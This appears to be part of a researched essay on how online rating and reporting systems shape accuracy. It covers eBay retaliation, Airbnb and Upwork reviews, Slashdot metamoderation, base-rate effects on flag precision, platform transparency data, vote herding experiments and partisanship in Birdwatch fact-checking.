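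As a result, almost all feedback was positive. Of 742,829 users with feedback, 67% had a perfect record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay deals, yet in one sample of American deals, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were not positive. Open retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2% of the deals in which both sides left feedback, but if the threat of retaliation deters buyers from leaving negative feedback, sellers seldom need to retaliate.

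### Ratings that sellers could not trace

In spring 2007, eBay kept its old ratings and added a second set that only buyers could give. Buyers scored the seller from 1 to 5 on the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery speed and shipping charges. The site showed only averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell who had given them low scores.

Some unhappy buyers gave sellers low detailed ratings but a positive open rating. In the old system, about 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1 left a positive open rating, as did 30% of those whose detailed ratings averaged 2. Sellers retaliated against 46.8% of the buyers who left a negative open rating, but against only 0.4% of those who combined the lowest detailed ratings with a positive open rating.

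As an invented example, suppose warning others is worth $3 to the buyer of the broken camera, filling in the form takes $1 of effort, and a negative mark in return would do $10 of damage. At a 46.8% risk of retaliation, an open complaint has an expected cost of 1 + 0.468 × 10 = $5.68, so the buyer stays quiet. At a 0.4% risk, an anonymous complaint has an expected cost of 1 + 0.004 × 10 = $1.04, so the buyer complains. The risk may have been higher than 46.8% for the buyers who stayed silent, because buyers facing an obviously vindictive seller were presumably the least likely to complain openly.

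Slightly under 2% of the detailed ratings averaged 1 or 2, even though buyers could now give low ratings safely. Mildly dissatisfied buyers may have given a 3 or a 4 instead, but the new ratings did not reveal a large number of furious buyers whose dissatisfaction had been hidden.

Nobody knows the true quality of each deal on eBay, so it is hard to tell whether the ratings there became more accurate. Bolton and colleagues built a small market in a laboratory with 192 students. In each round, three students bid for an item, the winner paid automatically, and the seller chose a quality from 0 to 100%. Buyers could not cheat, so a negative mark from a seller could only be retaliation. The researchers compared eBay's old rules with two alternatives.

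| Result | Old rules | Ratings hidden until both sides had decided | Old rules plus a rating only buyers could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Chance that a seller with a score of 10 delivered at least 90% quality | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Increase in market efficiency | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |

This is the best evidence that safer complaints improve accuracy. Buyers gave no more feedback than before, but the scores predicted quality much better.

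The change came mostly from middling goods. Buyers gave negative marks to very poor goods under all three sets of rules, but were harsher under the new rules when quality was between 40% and 99%. If the same holds elsewhere, fear of retaliation mainly protects mediocre sellers, and the worst ones draw complaints anyway. Unlike real shoppers, though, the students knew the exact quality of what they had bought.

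In 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Ebay Feedback To Become One-sided* reported eBay's explanation that retaliation had made buyers afraid to be honest. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with relatively poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. Some improvement was likely anyway, because unusually low scores are partly due to bad luck. But researchers at the Smith School of Business (2014) concluded that sellers who had manipulated the old system were opportunists who reformed once they could no longer retaliate.

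### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) describes an experiment by Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other. One group could read the other side's review before writing their own. For the other group, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted or a deadline had passed, a rule like the second one tested in the laboratory.

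Hiding the reviews made people somewhat franker. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests included negative text 12% more often and hosts 17% more often. Guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star.

One-star ratings of hosts fell by 31% because guests were less likely to retaliate against hosts who gave them lukewarm reviews. Retaliation makes negative ratings less reliable because it discourages honest complaints and adds dishonest ones. A site that removes retaliation could therefore end up with harsh ratings that are fewer but more accurate.

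Better reviews should eventually help guests choose better rooms, but Fradkin writes in the blog post *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. A change of a hundredth of a star may be too small to alter many bookings.

### Why freelancers' ratings kept rising

Hidden reviews did even less to curb high ratings on a large online labour market, which Holtz and Fradkin identify as Upwork. Employers and freelancers there already rated each other without first seeing the rating they had received. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports that the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating still rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

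Some of the rise in ratings reflected real improvement, because the written comments also became warmer. But employers also gave higher ratings for work they described in the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the rise over six years to falling standards.

The platform also began asking employers for a private rating, which it did not show to the freelancer or to future employers. Of those who privately said they would definitely not hire the same person again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Employers almost never praised a freelancer privately while criticizing them publicly. This strongly supports the design view, since the same employer judged the same job and only the audience differed.

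After ten months, the platform started to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. The scores began to rise immediately, though the tone of the written comments changed little. If employers had feared only retaliation, the scores should have stayed about the same. Filippas and colleagues infer that employers did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects.

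They think this reluctance reinforces itself, because as bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, which makes employers even less willing to give them. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, so a three-star rating went from 0.74 stars below average to 1.85 below.

Anonymity can't solve this problem, because a bad rating hurts the freelancer whoever gave it. The platform could make ratings less consequential, but then they would do less to deter bad work. People may be less reluctant to give bad ratings where they have no personal contact, and Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out. Someone flagging a stranger's hateful post might hesitate less than an employer rating a freelancer they have worked with.

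### Paying people to rate ferries

Ratings can be too generous even when a low rating would hurt nobody. *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people collected coins in a virtual world of islands. To travel between islands, players chose between two ferries, drawn from nine types with different speeds. They could see the average of other players' ratings, and after each ride they could add their own.

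During one half of the game, players earned a small bonus for each rating, which raised the share of rides they rated from 35% to 70%. The ratings also became more accurate, mainly because the mix of people giving them changed. Accuracy here means the share of the variation in a player's ratings that reflected the ferries' real speeds. It averaged 44% for players who rated more when paid and 20% for those whose behaviour the bonus did not change. When the bonus stopped, the first group rated far less often, but their remaining ratings were not significantly less accurate.

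UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most to Improve* reports that unpaid volunteers tended to rate ferries much better than they really were. Generous raters were also less accurate in general, and the average rating a person gave accounted for about 27% of the differences in accuracy.

Players may give high scores out of laziness, since they can click one without thinking. The researchers tested this by making extreme scores take up to three seconds longer to enter, and by recruiting workers with excellent records. Generous raters were still less accurate in both tests. The experiment doesn't establish why, but fear of retaliation is not a plausible reason, because the players were rating a ferry and could not receive a bad review in return.

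### The same idea with real guests

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports an experiment on about 655,000 Airbnb listings that had no reviews yet. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent either an ordinary reminder or an offer of a $25 coupon in exchange for a review.

The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. As in the ferry result, there were more ratings and they seemed less inflated. But five-star reviews from the coupon group were a slightly worse guide to later stays. After one of them, the listing's next review was about 0.02 stars lower than after a five-star review from the reminder group. Later guests at coupon listings also went on to book about 0.08 fewer nights on Airbnb, compared with an average of 5.6.

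One-star reviews from the two groups did not differ significantly in what they predicted, although they were too rare for a precise comparison. The clearest loss of accuracy was therefore in positive reviews. Payment compensates guests for the effort of writing a review but not for the discomfort of criticising a host they have met, so some guests who took the coupon may have written reviews that were kinder than their actual opinions.

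Payment also failed to elicit reviews of many of the worst stays, which are the most useful reviews for finding harm. Within the coupon group, stays that had led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely to get a review than other stays.

Airbnb's aggregation rule then hid much of what guests did report. At the time, the site showed a star rating only after three reviews and rounded the average to the nearest half star. If a listing had two five-star reviews, a third review of three stars brought the average to 4.33, and one of four stars brought it to 4.67. Both appeared as 4.5. After twenty five-star reviews, a single one-star review lowered the average to 4.81, so the site still displayed five stars. The guest's written review could still warn people.

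### Charging for downvotes

Stack Overflow deliberately took reputation points from users who cast downvotes. Its 2009 post *The Value of Downvoting, or, How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* argues that a site without downvotes loses information, because a score of zero could mean that a post is dull, mediocre or dangerously wrong. But the company also wanted people to think before they clicked. An upvote gave the author 10 points, while a downvote took 2 from the author and 1 from the voter. Users needed 100 points before they could downvote, and could cast at most 30 votes a day.

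These point values partly separate warning readers from punishing the author. An answer with one upvote and five downvotes leaves its author's reputation unchanged (10 − 5 × 2 = 0), but its score of −4 still warns readers. Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification*, a 2018 essay by Stack Overflow's co-founder, gives the same three point values and explains that downvotes were meant more to show readers that an answer was wrong than to punish its author. This design might reduce the reluctance that Filippas and colleagues describe, although the essay says a downvote still "feels like a slap in the face".

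The limits also penalize revenge. Somebody who used a whole day's votes against an enemy could take away 60 points, but would lose 30. A user who downvotes 30 dangerous answers loses the same number. In principle, the penalty should therefore raise precision, because people downvote only when they feel strongly, and lower recall, because some won't give up points to warn strangers.

By March 2009, users of the programming site had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, about ten to one, though these totals don't show whether the downvotes were right. On the Asian restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied, helpful votes outnumbered "unhelpful" ones by about 300 to one, even though an "unhelpful" vote was private and carried no penalty. Programmers were penalized for downvoting, yet downvotes made up a far larger share of their votes. This suggests that the penalty for a negative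 vote is only part of the explanation. Perhaps a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon bothers people more than a dull restaurant review does, or programmers feel more responsible for the quality of their site.

### When cheap and safe complaints are not enough

Making complaints easier and safer can clearly change what people report. The evidence that it also makes reports more accurate comes mainly from the eBay laboratory study and the ferry game, where the researchers knew the true quality. On Airbnb, one redesign reduced retaliation but had no measurable benefit to the market. Another paid for reviews, which increased their number but made five-star ratings slightly less informative.

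In nearly all these cases, the raters could also judge what they were rating. Better rules can encourage people to make complaints they have been holding back, but they can't help a user who doesn't realise that a command from a chatbot will delete every account.

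## Do raters agree less about harm, and are their flags less accurate?

Making complaints safer is worthwhile only if the people who complain are usually right. The technology forum Slashdot is a good place to check this, because some users judge whether others' votes were fair.

### Votes on votes at Slashdot

Slashdot scores each comment from −1 to 5. An ordinary comment starts at 1, an anonymous one at 0, and one by a highly regarded user at 2. The site picks users with a good record as moderators and gives each of them five points to use within three days. Each point raises or lowers a comment's score by one, and the moderator must choose a reason, such as "Insightful" or "Funny" for raising it and "Troll" or "Offtopic" for lowering it. Slashdot's guide, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, asks moderators to concentrate on promoting good comments and tells them not to mark a comment down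 just because they disagree with it.

In metamoderation, other users see a random selection of these marks, along with the comments and the reasons, and call each mark fair or unfair. Slashdot uses their verdicts to decide who may moderate again.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed Slashdot's logs for two months of 2003. In that time, moderators made 293,608 marks, 79% of them positive, and metamoderators gave 1,576,937 verdicts. The metamoderators agreed with 94% of positive marks and 77% of negative ones, so they were almost four times as likely to dispute a negative mark as a positive one (23% compared with 6%).

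This is what we would expect if negative votes carry less information, but it is evidence about reliability more than validity, because the metamoderators came from the same community and had no outside standard for bad comments. They also saw each moderator's decision before giving their own, which probably raised agreement with both positive and negative marks. The labels given as reasons may have lowered agreement with the negative marks, since a metamoderator might think a comment was poor but reject the label "Troll", which implies deliberate provocation. Positive labels leave less to dispute, and under the guide metamoderators need not worry about whether a comment was "Insightful" or merely "Informative".

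A wrong mark does little damage if somebody soon cancels it with an opposite one. Lampe and Resnick looked at Slashdot marks that at least two-thirds of metamoderators had called unfair. Other moderators had reversed 40% of the negative marks and 34% of the positive ones. They therefore corrected unfair criticism slightly more often than unfair praise, but left most of both in place.

Moderators were also less likely to reverse an unfair negative mark when the comment's score was low. They reversed 57% of these marks on comments with a score of 4, but only 25% on comments with a score of −1. A likely reason is that readers could hide comments below a chosen score, and the default settings already hid replies below 4. Moderators who read the site this way would never see most of the comments that had been unfairly marked down. An unfair positive mark, by contrast, shows the comment to more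 people who might object.

### Do bad comments sink faster?

Slashdot's moderators seemed to find bad comments much faster than good ones. Half of the comments they pushed down to a score of 0 or below got there within 28 minutes. Comments that reached 4 or more took a median of 148 minutes, by which time a typical discussion was nearly half over.

However, most comments started at 1, so they needed one negative mark to reach 0 but three positive ones to reach 4. If both kinds of mark arrived at random and at the same rate, the median wait for a third mark would be about 3.9 times the median wait for a first. The actual ratio was 5.3, so the extra steps explain much of the difference. They explain nearly all of it for the fastest tenth of comments, which took 2 minutes to sink and 19 to rise, a ratio of 9.5 compared with a predicted ratio of about 10.

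This calculation is simplified, because some comments started at other scores and moderators pay less attention to old discussions. Still, the timing is weak evidence that people recognise bad comments more easily. On a site that started every comment at 3, good comments might rise faster than bad ones sink.

### How rarity makes careful raters look careless

Flags can be much less accurate than approvals even if raters are equally good at judging both kinds of item. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comments are harmful, and that a rater catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The rater flags 16 harmful comments and 49 harmless ones, so about 25% of the flags are correct. Of the 935 comments the rater leaves alone, 931 (99.6%) are harmless.

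Being better at recognizing harm barely helps when harm is rare. If 20 of 1,000 comments were harmful, a rater who judged 95% of the harmful comments and 95% of the harmless ones correctly would make 19 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, for a precision of 28%.

Requiring flags from two of three independent raters helps much more, raising precision to about 72%. But raters often share their dislikes. Suppose that 3% of the harmless comments, or about 29, are so unpopular that every rater flags them, perhaps because they defend a company the forum's members hate. Each rater still wrongly flags 49 harmless comments, but only about 20 of those flags are scattered at random.

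| Who has to flag the comment | Harmful comments flagged, out of 20 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two of three, with independent mistakes | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Two of three, when everyone flags the 29 unpopular comments | 18 | 31 | 37% |

Adding raters can't solve the problem in the last row. A very large panel that decided by majority would flag all 20 harmful comments and all 29 unpopular ones, so its precision would be only about 40%. Shared political loyalties could lead raters to agree on flagging the unpopular comments.

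The social network Bluesky (2026) says that controversial posts often draw many reports from people who sincerely disagree about whether the posts break the rules. In 2025, 72.9% of reported accounts received more than one report. Some had broken the rules repeatedly, while others had posted something controversial or were the target of an organised campaign. Bluesky therefore doesn't remove posts based only on the number of reports, and reporting a post again doesn't speed up its review.

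Harm is usually much rarer than 2%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. At that base rate, the rater who catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 2%. Requiring two of three such independent raters to flag an item would raise precision only to about 16%.

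The same arithmetic could explain Slashdot's figures. Suppose that 85% of the comments moderators marked deserved a positive mark, and that moderators chose the wrong direction 8% of the time for good and bad comments alike. About 79% of their marks would be positive, and metamoderators who always judged correctly would agree with 92% of all marks. Both figures match the real site. The metamoderators would agree with 98% of the positive marks but only 67% of the negative ones, a wider gap than the real one of 94% and 77%. Slashdot's gap is therefore no evidence that its moderators were especially careless with negative marks, though readers still had good reason to trust a negative mark less than a positive one.

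### The same agreement, a lower kappa

Rarity also lowers Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. Suppose two raters agree on 96% of 1,000 comments. If each of them calls 500 comments harmful, they have 480 of those in common. They would agree on half of all comments by chance, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

Now suppose each rater calls only 40 comments harmful. If they disagree on 40 comments, both call the same 20 comments harmful. Chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96², or about 0.923, and kappa falls to (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Each rater agrees with 98% of the other's "harmless" labels but only half of the other's "harmful" ones.

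The lower kappa is a real problem if a site bans people on one rater's word, because a second rater would have disagreed half the time. But it doesn't show that people perceive harm less clearly than quality. If only 4% of comments were excellent, the same two raters could have just as much trouble agreeing on which ones those were, as the NeurIPS committees did when choosing which papers to accept.

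A fair comparison of positive and negative marks therefore needs equally rare good and bad items, or equal numbers of both. The flagging experiment by Enock and colleagues came close to equal numbers, and its participants erred mainly by flagging too few comments, not by flagging the wrong ones.

### How often platforms act on reports

Recent transparency reports give very different figures for how often a user's report leads to action. Snap publishes totals for Snapchat. Jodel, an app for anonymous chat with people nearby, has published figures for Saudi Arabia, and Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2025) covers the blogging site Tumblr. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association, reports content as a specialist body known as a "trusted flagger". Platforms in the EU must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers.

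| Who reported | Period | Number of reports | Share that led to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat users | January–June 2025 | 19.8 million | 32% |
| Jodel users in Saudi Arabia | July–December 2025 | 7.1 million | 70% |
| Tumblr users, for illegal content | January–June 2025 | 105 | 76% (broke some rule) |
| e-Enfance, to Snapchat | published 2026 | – | 43% |
| e-Enfance, to YouTube | published 2026 | – | 34.5% |
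| e-Enfance, to Facebook | published 2026 | – | 30% |
| e-Enfance, to X | published 2026 | – | slightly over 25% |

Jodel's 70% does not show that its users are twice as accurate as Snapchat's. The figure covers decisions made through Jodel's "user moderation system". If other users made those decisions, it partly measures agreement among users, as metamoderation does on Slashdot. Tumblr's share rose from 56% to 76% in half a year, which Automattic takes as a sign that its users are getting better at reporting. But with only 105 reports, a few frequent reporters could have changed the figure substantially.

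How often reports lead to enforcement also depends on the kind of harm. In the second half of 2025, Snap took about 50 enforcement actions per 100 reports about drugs, 37 per 100 about hate speech and 14 per 100 about harassment. Discord, a chat service, had a similar pattern five years earlier. GamesIndustry.biz's *Nearly 26% of Discord user reports in back half of 2020* gives action rates of 15% for harassment and 38% for extremist or violent content. A reviewer can often recognise a drug advert at a glance, but may not be able to tell whether an insult is a joke between friends.

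Snap's rates by category are approximate, because its staff classify a violation by the rule it broke, whatever category the user selected. A report of terrorism can therefore lead to an enforcement action for threats. In Snap's table, the "% of the Total Reports Enforced" column lists 61.8% for sexual content. This is the category's share of all enforcement actions, not the share of sexual content reports that Snap acted on.

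### Why a rejected report may still be right

Duplicate reports can make users look less accurate than they are. Suppose ten people report the same harmful post, and ten others each report a different harmless one. If the company removes only the harmful post, it has taken one action in response to 20 reports, or 5%, although half of the reports were correct. Unity, which makes software for video games, warns about this effect next to the total of 120,065 notices in its *Digital Services Act* (2025) report. Discord (2026) also warns that one incident can produce many reports, and that the number of reports does not measure how common harm is.

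Users and companies can also disagree about what counts as harm. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Discord received 477,909 reports of misinformation and took action against six accounts for it. Duplicate reports can hardly explain such a large difference. It seems more likely that users were reporting falsehoods Discord does not penalise than that they were almost always wrong about what was false. On Bluesky, moderators put a "rude" label on about 295,000 items, mostly posts that were unpleasant but did not break the harassment rules. Users who reported these posts for harassment were mistaken about the rules, even though they were right that the posts were nasty.

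Changes in a platform's rules can change how accurate the same users appear. Snap acted on 14 of every 100 weapons reports in the first half of 2025 and 28 of every 100 in the second, after it tightened its weapons policy. Its users' accuracy probably did not double in six months. Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* records a fall in the amount of content it acted on across a range of policy areas.

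The companies make mistakes too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 10% of removals on Facebook and fewer than 13% on Instagram were wrong. Discord reversed its decision for 10.37% of the accounts that appealed. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with about 65% of the restricted-goods removals it reviewed. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among all such removals is presumably much lower.

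Platforms can also reject reports that are correct. Suppose a company acts on 30 of 100 reports, is wrong about 3 of those, and wrongly rejects 10 of the other 70. The published share of reports acted on would be 30%, but 37 of the reports would be correct. The e-Enfance figures suggest that wrongful rejections may be common, because each of the four platforms removed less than half of what even specialists in child protection reported. The association may report unusually difficult cases, though, and some of its judgments may be stricter than the law or the platforms' rules.

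### What the reports can still tell us

None of these shares measures recall. Only about 3% of Bluesky's users reported anything in 2025, and they averaged eight reports each. When Bluesky started hiding toxic replies behind an extra click, daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. The replies were still there, but fewer people saw them. Users can also block an account without reporting it. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), a study of 34 million Bluesky users, found that blocks outnumbered official takedowns by several orders of magnitude.

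A flag that is wrong two-thirds of the time can still be far more informative about harm than a "like" that is almost always right. Only about 1 in 10,000 views on Snapchat is of content that breaks the rules, but about 1 report in 3 leads to action. Even allowing for duplicate reports and Snap's own errors, a report greatly raises the estimated chance of a violation. A like could barely change that estimate, since almost all content is acceptable to begin with.

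Flags are therefore useful for deciding what a reviewer should look at first, but a poor basis for automatic punishment. On these figures, a platform that penalised every reported Snapchat user would be wrong roughly twice as often as right.

The European Commission has introduced a common format for transparency reports, so researchers can compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Measuring the accuracy of users' reports would take a different check. A platform could give independent reviewers a random mix of reported and unreported posts without telling them which were which. The share of reported posts they judged harmful would give the precision of users' flags, and the harmful posts they found among the unreported ones would help estimate how much harm nobody had flagged.

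## Do partisanship and earlier votes distort negative votes more?

A second flag adds little information if the reader who raised it was copying visible votes, which researchers call herding, or objecting out of the same party loyalty as the first. Either influence could affect praise as well as complaints.

### One false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested herding in a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers chose comments at random to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote. The three groups should therefore have been equally good on average, so later differences in their scores could be attributed to the false votes.

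The false upvotes made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. These comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean was 1.9, according to Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The false downvotes attracted further downvotes, but these were offset by even more upvotes from readers who seemed to think the comment deserved better.

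On this site, earlier votes distorted praise more than criticism. But the experiment assigned downvotes at random, regardless of quality, so cancelling them made the scores more accurate. It doesn't show whether readers would also cancel a downvote that a comment deserved. Aral reports that users were quick to counter poor ratings on their friends' comments, and they might do that for bad comments too.

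Part of the correction may have been due to extra attention. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says both kinds of false vote led more people to vote. If a site's users cast five upvotes for every downvote, six extra votes will raise a score by four, even if a false downvote prompted them. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked whether the result reflected a positive bias specific to this site. Extra attention can't explain the whole correction, though, because the false votes also changed the proportion of upvotes that the same groups of users gave.

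### Why Reddit gave a different answer

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) describes a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers measured the post's score, minus the experimental vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds an experiment on comments.

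| Items in the experiment | Effect of a false upvote on the average final score | Effect of a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| 101,281 comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| 93,019 Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments | Not significant | −37% |

A likely reason for the conflict is visibility. The unnamed site listed comments by time, so a comment with a false downvote stayed visible and readers could correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one early downvote may push a comment out of sight, and Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the comments did so badly. But they did not record each comment's position, so they could not test this. Slashdot's moderators likewise reversed fewer unfair negative marks when a comment's score was already low.

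Readers on two sites can be equally willing to correct a false downvote but fail on one of them because fewer people see the comment. Suppose 100 readers would normally give a comment ten upvotes and two downvotes, for a score of 8. After a false downvote, they instead give it twelve upvotes and three downvotes, which returns the score to 12 − 3 − 1 = 8. On a site where the false downvote also moves the comment down the page, so that only 40 people read it, the same voting rates produce 4.8 upvotes and 1.2 downvotes, for a score of 4.8 − 1.2 − 1 = 2.6.

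The averages in the table can mislead because a few hits dominate Reddit's scores. If 99 comments score 2 and one scores 2,000, the average is about 22. If the hit had scored only 1,000, the average would be about 12, even with the other 99 scores unchanged. Glenski and Weninger therefore also used a test based on the rank order of the scores, which a few hits can't dominate. By that test, the false upvotes did make a significant difference to comments.

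For posts, it is hard to say which kind of false vote mattered more. A false downvote lowered the median score from 2 to 1, while a false upvote left it at 2. But a false upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, and a false downvote had no visible effect on that chance. For comments, however, a false downvote reduced the chance of a very high score by 46.6%.

Research on star ratings also finds herding in both directions. The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (2019) warns managers that negative word of mouth leads to more of the same, just as positive does. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, however, argues that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. That seems plausible as long as people still come across the underrated item, but ranking by votes can prevent this.

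In 2013, Reddit began letting moderators hide the scores of new comments for a while to discourage bandwagon voting. Hiding scores should reduce copying, but if the hidden votes still determine the order of the comments, a comment that is voted down the page will still lose readers. Groups that organise mass downvoting or mass reporting can exploit this, since a few early votes may decide what everybody else sees.

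### Who flagged whom on Birdwatch

Political loyalty can lead people to the same verdict even if they never see one another's votes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisanship on Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes that Twitter started in January 2021. Participants could mark a tweet as misleading, write a note to explain why, and rate other people's notes.

Participants mostly went after the other side. Democrats were about three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were about 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's as a Republican's, according to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022). Allen, Martel and Rand also found that information about the users, above all their party, predicted judgments far better than the content of the tweets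 and notes did. The ratings of notes were just as partisan:

| Who rated the note | Share of Democrats' notes rated helpful | Share of Republicans' notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Each party preferred its own notes, so a difference in quality can't easily explain this table. If Democrats had simply written better notes, Republicans should have preferred them too.

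If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rated each note, the average note by a Democrat would be rated helpful 54.5% of the time and the average note by a Republican 65.2%. Republicans' notes would score higher because Democrats rated their opponents' notes more generously than Republicans did. A simple vote count would therefore penalise the side with harsher opponents, regardless of which side wrote better notes.

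Partisanship clearly affected positive marks as well as negative ones. Some of the positive marks in the 83.1% and 87.1% figures are presumably undeserved, just as some of the rejections across party lines are. Somebody would have to grade the notes independently to find out which error is larger.

### Biased targets and mostly correct flags

The flags on tweets are easier to check. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that Birdwatch participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag on 49 of them (86%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 93%. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree is also a lenient standard. If two fact-checkers each independently objected to 20% of accurate tweets, at least one of them would object to 36% of those tweets.

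A larger check had a similar result. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues had two fact-checkers assess 461 tweets that participants had flagged in the first months of the pilot. Of the notes that called these tweets misleading, 79.4% agreed with the fact-checkers. The next table divides the flags by the tweet's accuracy and political slant, leaving out users whose politics the researchers could not infer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

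| Target of the flag | Misleading tweets | Accurate tweets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets favouring the other side | 67.1% of all flags | 16.2% | 81% |
| Tweets favouring the flagger's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% | 71% |

About five in six flags were on tweets from the other side, and these flags were, if anything, more accurate than those on tweets from the flagger's own side. The ten-point difference in accuracy may not mean much, because many of the flags were on the same tweets. Still, the result counts against the idea that partisans flag whatever they dislike, since they seem to look for mistakes in their opponents' tweets and usually find real ones.

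Martel and colleagues also ran a survey in which people had less choice about what to look at. They showed 2,380 Americans the same 80 headlines, 30 of them false, and asked them to flag anything false or misleading and explain why. The study estimated that the odds of a flag (the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) were almost five times as high when a headline was false, but only about 1.25 times as high when it favoured the other party.

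Party therefore mattered much less when everyone saw the same list. The comparison is rough, because survey participants were told to look for falsehoods and may have been less political than people who volunteer to check tweets. But it suggests that much of the bias on Birdwatch came from which tweets people chose to examine, and less from how they judged those tweets.

Martel and colleagues found that participants with stronger political motivation flagged headlines more often and more accurately. They measured this motivation by hostility to the other party, strength of opinion on policy issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, compared with 5,305 and 61.5% for the other half. Random flagging would have put 37.5% of flags on false headlines. Knowledge could explain some of the more motivated half's advantage, although the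 researchers found a broadly similar pattern when they looked at hostility separately.

On Birdwatch, political extremity made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the flags by the more extreme half of users, 78.9% were on misleading tweets, compared with 79.1% for the more moderate half. The extreme half wrote twice as many of the flags that the fact-checkers assessed, so excluding it would have removed about two-thirds of the correct ones. Of the 4,025 people in the pilot, 74% never wrote a note.

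Martel argues in *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact checking* that the wish to be accurate and the wish to help one's party operate separately. To illustrate how that could work with invented numbers, suppose that flagging a post takes 5 units of motivation, and that a user gets 4 from seeing a falsehood and 2 from seeing an attack on their party. The user wouldn't flag a post that is only false or only hostile to their party, but would flag one that is both, because the two motives add up to 6. Without party loyalty, the user would flag nothing, because a falsehood alone supplies only 4 units.

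Martel and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument. If the attack were worth 6 units to the user, the user would flag every hostile post, accurate or not. They suspect the most extreme zealots may behave this way. Their data are also observational, so the data can't show what would happen if a platform deliberately made its users more partisan. About three-quarters of the 461 tweets were about politics, where loyalty is a stronger incentive than it would be for, say, a false claim about a kitchen appliance.

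### What goes unflagged

Even when every flag is correct, the totals can be unfair to one party. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each post 100 misleading tweets. A group of Democratic checkers flags 60 of the Republican tweets and 20 of the Democratic ones. A Republican group, equally biased but a third of the size, flags 20 Democratic tweets and about 7 Republican ones. If the groups never flag the same tweet, about 67 Republican tweets and 40 Democratic ones get a flag. Anyone who counted the flags would conclude that Republicans mislead people about 1.7 times as often as Democrats.

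The two sides can check each other's claims, as Rand hopes, only if both take part. Twitter tried to admit a balanced group to the pilot, and the average participant was close to the political centre. In a forum where nearly all members support one party, a falsehood that flatters that party may go unflagged because few readers have a motive to check it.

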